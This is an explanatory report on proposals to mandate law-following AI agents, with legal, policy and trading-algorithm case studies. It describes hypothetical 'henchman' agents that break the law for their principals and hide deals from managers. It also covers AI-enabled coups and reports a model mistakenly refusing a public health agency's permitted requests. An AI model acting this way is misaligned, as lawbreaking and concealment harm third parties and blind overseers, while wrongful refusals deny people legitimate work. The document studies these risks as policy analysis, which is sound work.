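# Proposals to Require AI Agents to Follow the Law

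## What is law-following AI, and what would a mandate require?

Law-following AI is a proposed kind of AI agent that refuses to break the law, even when the person or company it works for orders it to. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or running code, with limited supervision. Some legal scholars want governments to require AI agents to be law-following, at least for certain uses. Under such a mandate, no one could sell, deploy or use the agents it covers unless they were law-following. The proposal took its present form in a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*.

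Suppose a chocolate maker uses an AI agent to buy hazelnuts and tells it to cut ingredient costs. The agent compares bids, places orders, and exchanges messages with the purchasing agent of a rival firm that buys from the same growers. If the two agents agreed not to pay above a certain price, the growers would have to lower their prices and both firms would earn more. Nobody at the chocolate maker has asked for or ruled out such an agreement, but competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals to make it.

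How the agent responds depends on how the developer built it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to the party it serves and will break the law for that party's benefit. A henchman would weigh the saving on hazelnuts against the likely fine and the chance of getting caught. It would make the deal only if the risk looked low enough, and it might then hide the deal from the firm's managers so that they could plausibly deny knowing. A law-following agent would refuse the deal whatever the odds. It would still bargain hard, buy in bulk and look for growers elsewhere, because it is as loyal as the henchman within the law.

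If a manager heard about the rival's agent and ordered a price agreement, the law-following agent would refuse that too. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, includes both refusals in its definition: a law-following agent refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to lawful ends. The refusal of illegal means may well matter more often, because people who delegate dirty work usually name the result they want and avoid asking about the method.

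### Why a loyal agent need not be a lawful one

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from agency law, the body of law about people who act for others. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this case the chocolate maker. AI safety researchers use a related term, intent alignment, for an AI system reliably doing what its principal intends. Both ideas describe the relation between agent and principal, and leave out third parties such as the hazelnut growers. An agent could do exactly what its principal intends and still rob everyone else. Whether such an agent obeys the law depends on whether its principal cares about the law.

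The henchman and the law-following agent may behave identically for months, as long as breaking the law brings no advantage. They differ in disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones nobody has tested. O'Keefe and colleagues explain this difference with a contrast from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 of a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the penalties he might face. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view" and treat a legal rule as a standard for their own conduct. Software can fit Hart's description without having a conscience if it acts as such a person would, including when nobody is watching.

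### The argument for building it in

The Fordham article bases its case on a comparison with human staff. A human buyer who thought of the hazelnut deal would have reasons to drop it. Price-fixing can lead to a prison sentence in the United States, and under agency law an agent has to obey only lawful instructions and remains personally liable for breaking the law on a principal's orders. The buyer might also think the deal was wrong. Legal systems rely on both liability and conscience. Agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has a legal duty independent of the principal's wishes, which was safe while all agents were people or bodies run by people.

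An AI agent doing the buyer's job would lack these restraints. It cannot go to prison, has no career or reputation to protect, and has no equivalent of personal morality unless someone supplies one. It may even make a better accomplice than a human, because it will not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence and its owner may be able to erase its memory.

O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why AI agents will not follow the law by default. First, developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an agent does what its principal intends, so even a law-abiding principal may end up with an agent that breaks the law. Second, where developers do succeed, a principal who wants to break the law will have an agent willing to help. Legal constraints also limit how an agent can pursue its principal's goals, so some buyers will prefer an agent without them, and sellers will have a reason to provide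 one.

This argument depends heavily on the phrase "by default", which is open to challenge because nobody sells an untrained agent. O'Keefe and colleagues report that Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models steered them away from illegal activity, and that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, included an instruction to comply with applicable laws. They take this as a sign that the idea is workable, but admit that it is unclear how well the deployed systems obey. Researchers have begun to study compliance. In a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt adapted a classic survey on why people obey the law and gave it to nine AI models. The survey measures the compliance models report in their answers, which may differ from how they act when given, for example, a purchasing budget.

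*Law-Following AI* supports keeping penalties for companies such as the chocolate maker, but questions whether they suffice without rules for the software itself when the stakes are high. An agent's violations may be hard to detect, and it may be hard to prove that they caused the harm. Some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages a court might award. Governments enjoy legal immunities, which is one reason the paper proposes starting with agents that act for the state.

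Design therefore has to restrain AI agents in the way that fear and conscience restrain people. The article draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed that regulators can shape conduct through the way things are built as well as through punishment. A speed bump, for example, slows cars without a police officer. Law already treats corporations, which are also artificial actors, in roughly this way. American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors who knowingly lead a company into illegality breach their duty to it. The parallel is loose, since these measures work largely by threatening people or by acting after the fact, but it shows that legislators have long refused to rely on damages suits alone to keep powerful artificial bodies within the law.

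Earlier scholars who considered the idea mostly imagined programmers translating statutes into code, and doubted that it could be done. Language models make the idea more feasible because they can read the statutes. The article's evidence is modest. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations behind, and the article's argument relies on the trend of improvement rather than on these scores.

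The proposal also treats AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights, so that an agent can be said to "obey" the law. This step is more controversial among lawyers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025), a critical study, calls it the proposal's central innovation. The argument for it uses an analogy. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. A mandate could probably do without the new legal category, because a legislature could put every duty on developers and users and define the forbidden conduct as whatever would be illegal if a person did it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that a founder staffs entirely with AI agents, whose conduct will either comply with the law or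 violate it, whatever their legal status.

Instead of requiring agents to follow the law, developers could give them moral constraints that principals cannot override, and to some extent they already do. But people disagree about whose morals agents should follow. In 2024 Google's Gemini image generator, which the company had tuned to show a range of people, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused AI companies of building their own politics into their products. Statutes have a better claim to bind everyone because elected bodies pass them. They are also written down, and courts can settle what they mean. The proposal does not treat the law as a complete guide to good conduct, and it would let agents engage in moral reasoning as well.

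### From a research idea to a policy

The proposal began as a suggestion to AI safety researchers. Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in a series of forum posts also called *Law-Following AI*, argued that work on making AI systems follow laws would improve the long-term future. The opening post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined such a system as one that rigorously complies with "some defined set of human-originating rules". It gave the example of a mover carrying a box, who may not knock over a stranger's vase to save time. The system would give legal risk heavy weight but would not minimise every legal risk, since that would make it too cautious to be useful. When unsure, it would consult a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another program.

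Readers objected immediately. One commenter argued that if an AI system already served human wellbeing, adding any law could only make it worse, and that a very capable system would end up applying old statutes to situations their drafters never imagined. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant all laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. They can both be right, because the objection applies to an AI system with excellent values, which nobody knows how to build reliably. Another commenter wanted the system to exclude illegal actions before weighing its options, the way a chess program never considers an illegal move. That approach is simpler, but it assumes that the line between legal and illegal is as sharp as it is in chess.

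By 2025 the research idea had become a policy proposal, and the term "law-following AI" now covers two claims. The first is that developers should build law-following agents, and the second is that governments should require them. Someone could easily accept the first and reject the second. For example, they might think that any decent company would sell the chocolate maker an agent that refuses to join a cartel, but still fear that a licensing office for software would harm innovation and personal liberty. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a mandate could endanger both.

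To argue that developers must build law-following AI, and not only that they should, one has to believe that the market will leave a serious gap, that someone can tell a law-following agent from a henchman before it goes into use, and that the benefit is worth the cost and the added state power. The evidence on the first point is mixed. The large developers already tell their models to obey the law, and fear of lawsuits and bad publicity gives their customers reason to want law-following agents. But voluntary practice cannot reach buyers who are looking for a henchman. A mandate is aimed at those buyers, who are also among the most likely to ignore it.

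### What governments could do

Legal writers classify the available tools by when they apply. An ex ante rule must be met before a product is used, such as the requirement to hold a driving licence. An ex post rule applies after harm or a violation, such as liability for damages after a crash. Most countries regulate driving with both kinds of rule, and could regulate AI agents the same way. The main instruments, from least to most coercive, would apply to the hazelnut case as follows.

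1. Voluntary standards. Developers or industry bodies publish a standard for law-following agents and promise to meet it. The chocolate maker remains free to buy a different agent.
2. Procurement conditions. A government buys only agents that meet the standard. This binds nobody who does not want the government's custom, though a large buyer can shift what developers offer to everyone.
3. Liability. The growers sue after the cartel comes to light, and the chocolate maker, the developer or both have to pay. A legislature could go further and treat the mere use of a henchman as a failure of reasonable care, or fine its owner even where no harm followed.
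4. Mandates for high-risk uses. Before an agent may work in a listed role, for instance in a prison or a police force, someone has to show that it is law-following, perhaps by a minimum score on a test. Buying hazelnuts would probably not be on the list.
5. A general mandate. Every AI agent has to meet the requirement, the chocolate maker's included, whatever its task. The strictest version would make it an offence even to possess a henchman.

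This order is rough, since heavy punitive damages could hurt a developer more than a cheap test for a narrow class of products. Other options fall between these steps. For example, a law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how the agents did in tests, without giving an official the power to block a release.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue for the fourth rung, mainly for government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version for general readers, calls for verification before anyone entrusts agents with government power. In the Fordham article, O'Keefe and colleagues say they are uncertain which advance requirements are justified for private firms. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They care most about core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they leave the exact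 list open. Critics who object that an agent would refuse to jaywalk are criticizing a broader proposal than the one in the article.

No jurisdiction appears to have had a general law-following mandate for AI agents by December 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the new US state laws on the most advanced models, in California, New York and Illinois, as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2024, came closer. It named "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models would commit to consider, though this is much weaker than a duty to prove the tendency is absent. Existing binding rules that build legal compliance into automated systems cover only particular activities, such as securities trading and driving, or particular services,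 such as generative AI in China.

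## Why begin with AI agents that act for the state?

O'Keefe and colleagues would apply a mandate to government first, because the usual remedies for lawbreaking are weakest there. Their Fordham article illustrates this with a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After the prisoner insults a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a note in which the prison doctor tells the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer to seek an emergency court order, but the lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and by then it is too late.

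If the warden is human, the prisoner can probably get compensation. He cannot sue the state for damages without its consent, because it has sovereign immunity. But a federal statute, Section 1983, lets him sue the warden personally for violating his constitutional rights. Officials often defeat such suits with qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. That defence would probably fail here, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that prison staff may not intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment. The state would then probably pay, since states commonly agree to cover the damages their officials owe.

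Suppose instead that an AI agent runs the prison, sends orders to the staff by computer, and forges the same note. The prisoner has the same injury but nobody to sue. Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", and software is not one. The pharmacist believed the note and so did not knowingly deny anyone treatment. The state is still immune, and its agreement to cover its officials' damages does not help the prisoner because no official owes any.

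A legislature could close this gap without regulating the software, by making the state pay whenever its agent does something for which an official would be liable. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list a new right to sue the federal government and changes to Section 1983 as questions for researchers. The prisoner in the example might also sue the official who put the agent in charge of the prison, but would probably have to show that this official was personally at fault. Better remedies would still come after the injury, while an agent that refused to forge the note would have saved the prisoner's sight.

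Federal officials are harder to sue than state ones. In 1971, in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents*, the Supreme Court allowed damages suits against them for constitutional violations, but it has since cut back such suits dramatically. For most ordinary wrongs committed on the job, a statute makes the United States the defendant in the employee's place. An official who wilfully violates someone's rights can still go to prison, but that threat does not work on an AI agent.

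### Staff who can refuse

Government AI agents could also do more damage than most private ones. Their possible tasks, according to the Fordham article, include issuing subpoenas, searching tax records, deciding who gets benefits, flying military drones and giving orders to soldiers. Governments already screen the people who do such work, and O'Keefe and colleagues would extend this screening to AI agents. In the United States, convicted felons generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces, and they can rarely get a security clearance. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear.

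Their larger worry is that AI agents could replace the staff altogether. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to stay in power. If AI systems could do this work, a small group, or even one person, might seize power without persuading anyone to help. They think this could happen even in established democracies. Their analysis concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, so their case is more extreme than the prison.

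The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sees a more gradual danger. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argued that AI will concentrate power in the US presidency. DiNapoli (2026), replying to him, quotes his central claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". An abstract circulated by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists several mechanisms: new emergency powers, almost complete automated enforcement, propaganda, and weaker oversight of national security. Another is that AI could apply the president's preferences to decisions at every level of the executive branch, whereas a presidential order now passes through many people, who may question it, delay it, resign or call a reporter.

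O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter explain why those people sometimes refuse. The law protects employees who decline to break it, a later administration might prosecute those who go along, and many have political or moral commitments. Some also expose wrongdoing, as insiders did with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Developers, however, would have to build government AI agents to keep secrets. These agents could also act too quickly for a court to stop them, and they could act online without revealing that they worked for the government.

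These scandals only partly support the argument. At My Lai and Abu Ghraib, people carried out the abuses, and others reported them only afterwards. Nobody knows how many illegal orders fail because staff resist, or how many leaders never give such orders because they expect resistance. Human reluctance is plausibly an important safeguard, but the evidence for this consists of examples and reasoning about incentives.

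A law-following agent would also replace only part of this safeguard. Human staff sometimes resist orders that are lawful but cruel or foolish, and a law-following agent would carry those out promptly. Some people would welcome that, because officials who stall lawful policies obstruct the programme that voters elected the president to carry out. Either way, a president with a law-following AI workforce would be more powerful than one with today's civil service. The mandate would limit that power to lawful ends, but that helps only if the law sets adequate limits.

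Governments could avoid these dangers by not using AI agents in sensitive roles. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when that would be right, but they give reasons to doubt this approach. Citizens would lose the benefit of faster and cheaper services. Officials may need AI systems they trust to supervise private ones that are too capable for people to check unaided. Rival states may adopt agents anyway, and the United States might then feel forced to follow. Under a law-following requirement, a government could use agents while debating which laws should bind them.

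### Four ways to impose the requirement

In the United States, Congress could pass a statute that bars agencies from using AI agents in listed roles unless the agents meet a law-following standard. It could instead add a budget condition that bars agencies from spending money on agents that fail the standard. The president could impose the requirement on agencies by executive order, or an agency could write it into its contracts with suppliers.

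A statute is the hardest to enact but the most durable, since it binds later presidents until Congress changes it. A budget condition draws on Congress's control of spending, but it usually needs renewal with the budget. An executive order is quick to issue, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A contract is the easiest to write, but the agency that writes it can agree to change it, and the officials drafting it are the ones the requirement is supposed to restrain. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask how far Congress may go in attaching conditions to purchases, and whether it should approve individual AI systems for particular functions.

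Federal purchasing policy already sets general terms for AI. In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which directed agencies to use the best American AI and improve their services. OMB's companion memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires agencies to acquire effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. An effective, reasonably priced agent could still carry out an illegal order, so buyers who wanted a law-following agent would need to ask for that specifically.

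President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", uses federal purchasing to influence how AI models behave. It sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. That December, Vought (2025) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, with instructions for applying them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, gives March 11, 2026 as the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing policies, and advises contractors to read new contract clauses carefully. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its contracting officers and to those of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The president's view of how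 models should behave had become instructions to contracting officers within ten months, without a vote in Congress.

The government could also impose a law-following requirement through purchasing conditions, but it would have the same weaknesses. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for scrutinising existing contracts too lightly. The guidance exempts some uses, such as models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration. It will also lapse in December 2027 unless the OMB director intervenes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The order is also controversial because a government can use purchasing conditions to promote its own politics.

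### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over who may limit a military AI system. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

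The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's reasons. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough to conduct lethal operations by itself. It also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court with a brief on how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to that data.

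On January 9 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Department's systems was a significant risk.

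The Department feared that Anthropic might stop Claude from working when the military needed it. Officials cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which the company suggested was a misunderstanding. The California court found on August 27 that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in national security systems. It ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and it set aside one of the two designations. It added that the Department was free to choose a different supplier.

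On September 25 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation, which rested on a broader statute from 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the statute covers anyone who might manipulate a product's design to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote off-switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Department could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

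Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

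### Who decides what is lawful?

Neither side in this dispute asked for a law-following agent. Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract, and the California court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Department used Claude. The limits also covered surveillance that might be lawful, which was part of the reason for having them.

The Department's clause refers to the law but leaves the Department to decide what the law allows. Suppose an official orders an AI agent to compile files on the members of a protest group, and department lawyers approve the order on a weak theory. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the supplier has no ground to object unless it can show that the order is illegal, and it will probably never hear of it. A law-following agent would assess the order before acting and refuse if it found it illegal, regardless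 of the lawyers' opinion or the contract's terms. It would also carry out lawful surveillance that Anthropic's terms prohibited.

The appeals court's reasoning could make it risky for a military supplier to build such an agent voluntarily. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas on the fear that Anthropic might block functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". A model trained to refuse illegal orders would also sometimes decline to work, and if the Department considered a refused order lawful, it might call the developer a risk too. The court did not decide that question, and the full court may yet narrow the ruling. But the possibility strengthens the case for a statute, because a supplier that built in refusals to comply with an act of Congress would be in a much stronger position than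 one that did so by choice.

A statute would not settle whose reading of the law the agent should use. Inside the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises agencies on what the law permits, and its opinions normally prevail. An agent that accepted every such opinion would be following the law as the president's own lawyers describe it, while one that rejected them would put a software developer's model's interpretation above that of officials appointed by an elected president. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter recognise the danger of biased opinions that approve harmful uses of AI, and ask whether the office needs reform and whether developers could build government agents to comply automatically with court orders. Automatic compliance is the more promising idea, because judges are independent of the president and their orders name specific acts, though it would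 do little about conduct that has not yet come before a court.

### War, emergencies and secrecy

Many people who accept limits on a benefits office would reject them for an army. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the appeals court, argues that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". It says decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This is a good objection to restrictions that a company invents, but a weaker one to a law-following mandate, because the mandate's limits would come from Congress, the Constitution and the treaties the country has joined, and they already bind human soldiers.

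Mistaken refusals are a more difficult problem for the proposal. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. A similar mistake during a missile attack could lead to deaths before anyone had time to fix it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court hearing. An enemy might also learn what makes an agent refuse and stage it, for example by making a military target look like a hospital. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise the risk of such exploitation as an open question, and ask whether agents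 should have built-in legal constraints that commanders cannot easily override.

The Fordham article argues that lawless agents could do the most harm in the military, the intelligence services and the police, and that a law-following requirement would let these institutions use agents more safely. This is a better answer to people who would ban military agents than to a commander who fears that an agent will wrongly refuse an order. One compromise would be to limit the requirement at first to clear and grave violations, such as firing on people who have surrendered. An agent that was unsure whether an order was lawful would ask a human officer and record the answer. Many doubtful orders would still be left to human judgment, but a named person would be responsible for them.

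In an emergency, officials may need to do things that would normally be illegal. Statutes already allow much of this by giving presidents special powers in a crisis, and a law-following agent could act under those powers. But a president could declare an emergency on false grounds. If the agent could not question the declaration, it would treat almost anything as lawful, and even if it were able to, it might lack the secret intelligence needed to judge. Courts are also cautious in such cases. In April the judges in Washington refused to suspend the Anthropic designation while they considered it, partly because they did not want to manage the Department's access to AI during an active military conflict.

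Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether a government agent meets the requirement. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest research into agents that report suspected abuses to Congress, send updates to selected committees, or undergo audits by other AI systems that reveal no sensitive information. Each idea has an obvious difficulty. For example, an agent that can send secrets to a committee could do so by mistake, and the executive branch would probably resist buying it.

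### What starting with the state leaves out

A rule for government agents would not apply to the chocolate maker's hazelnut cartel. It might also miss the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name, alongside heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Such a leader could use the company's own systems without ever selling anything to the government. Officials could also avoid the rule by giving legally doubtful work to a contractor, unless the rule covered agents that contractors use on the state's behalf.

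O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if private agents reliably followed the law, the state could spend less on policing them and would have fewer reasons to search people's homes and records. But a private company has no sovereign immunity, so its victims can sue it, and the state can fine it or prosecute its managers. For most companies, legislators can therefore see how well ordinary liability works before they add advance requirements. The leader of an AI project who planned a coup would have little reason to fear a lawsuit, though, so proponents who take that danger seriously have reason to cover the largest developers from the beginning as well.

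## How does the law already build compliance into trading algorithms?

Securities regulators have required US brokers since 2011, and EU investment firms since 2018, to put controls on their trading systems that act before an order reaches a market. This is a form of compliance by design, which means building a product to obey legal rules as it operates, rather than relying only on lawsuits and penalties after a violation.

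A trading algorithm is software that decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. Some algorithms choose what to buy. Others carry out a decision someone has already made, for instance by splitting the sale of a million shares into small orders spread over a day so that the price does not drop. Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

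A trading algorithm can manipulate a market, for example by spoofing. It places large buy orders that it will cancel, which makes other traders think demand is strong, and then sells to them at a higher price. An algorithm can also accidentally disrupt a market by sending a flood of mistaken orders that push prices far from what the news would justify. The firm running the algorithm tends to profit from manipulation but lose money on mistaken orders.

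### The European rules, from testing to shutdown

Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's directive on markets in financial instruments, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls on their systems. The controls must keep the systems within limits, prevent erroneous orders and avoid contributing to a disorderly market. They must also ensure that nobody can use the systems for a purpose contrary to an exchange's rules or to the Market Abuse Regulation, which bans manipulation. Firms must tell regulators that they trade by algorithm, and regulators may ask for their strategies, limits and test results.

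The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires that before a firm deploys an algorithm that executes orders, it test the algorithm away from live trading. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of the exchanges it uses, and keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on how many financial instruments the algorithm may trade, how large its orders and positions may be, and how many markets it may use. The regulation does not require a public authority to approve the algorithm.

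Once the algorithm is running, automatic checks screen its orders. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits block orders of unusual value or volume. An execution throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it.

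If something goes wrong anyway, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". It cannot undo completed trades. The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible, so that it knows which orders to cancel.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A separate surveillance system looks for signs of manipulation, but its alerts may come as late as the next trading day. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must always have access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. Every year the firm assesses its own compliance and tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest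 volume of the previous six months. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

### A gatekeeper in the United States

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Other investors reach the market through these firms, so the SEC made the firms gatekeepers.

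The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires financial controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. It also requires regulatory controls "reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements", meaning the securities laws and exchange rules that apply to market access. For example, a broker must block an order from someone who is not allowed to trade the security. The broker must generally keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

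The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the US rule covers all orders, whether a trader typed them or a computer generated them. The EU regulation lists what a firm must test in the algorithm itself, while the US rule has no such list and focuses on the orders the algorithm produces. A broker can therefore apply the same checks to orders from a customer's software without knowing how that software works.

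### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, broke the Market Access Rule soon after it took effect. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once activated the old function.

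When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to fail in the same way.

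Knight lost more than $460 million. The losses brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, and the SEC later fined it $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). The most important missing control was a check on orders just before they left the router. A program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have caught the error almost at once. Knight also had no automatic block tied to a limit on the firm's total exposure, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its staff had reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule.

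Many of the router's orders were short sales, meaning sales of shares the seller does not own. US rules require brokers to mark such orders and to have reasonable grounds to believe that they can borrow the shares. The router's orders met neither requirement, so the SEC found that Knight had violated these rules as well. It held the firm responsible even though nobody there intended the violations and the software had no understanding of the law.

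### Citigroup in 2022

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the figure in the wrong field, which created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the "soft" warnings, which a trader may dismiss. "Hard" blocks, which no trader can override, stopped $248 billion. The other $196 billion went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which blocked a few more orders and began to sell the rest as instructed, in slices meant to last all day.

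Controls in that system suspended another $163 billion of orders during the selling. The trader cancelled the remainder about 15 minutes after entering the order. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the error cost Citigroup $48 million.

The main failure was the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares. The same business in New York had used one since 2013. Monitoring also failed. A team covering for absent colleagues did not pass on 284 alerts, and another team sent its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

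In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large UK firms, fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that supervisors had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. Those rules, in the *Algorithmic Trading* part of the PRA Rulebook, reproduce the main duty in Article 17 of MiFID II.

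The controls stopped most of the mistaken order, and Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of it. Still, the case shows that a warning is weak protection when a busy person can click through it, and that a regulator can know about poor controls for years before an accident leads to a fine.

### How well firms comply, and what changes with AI

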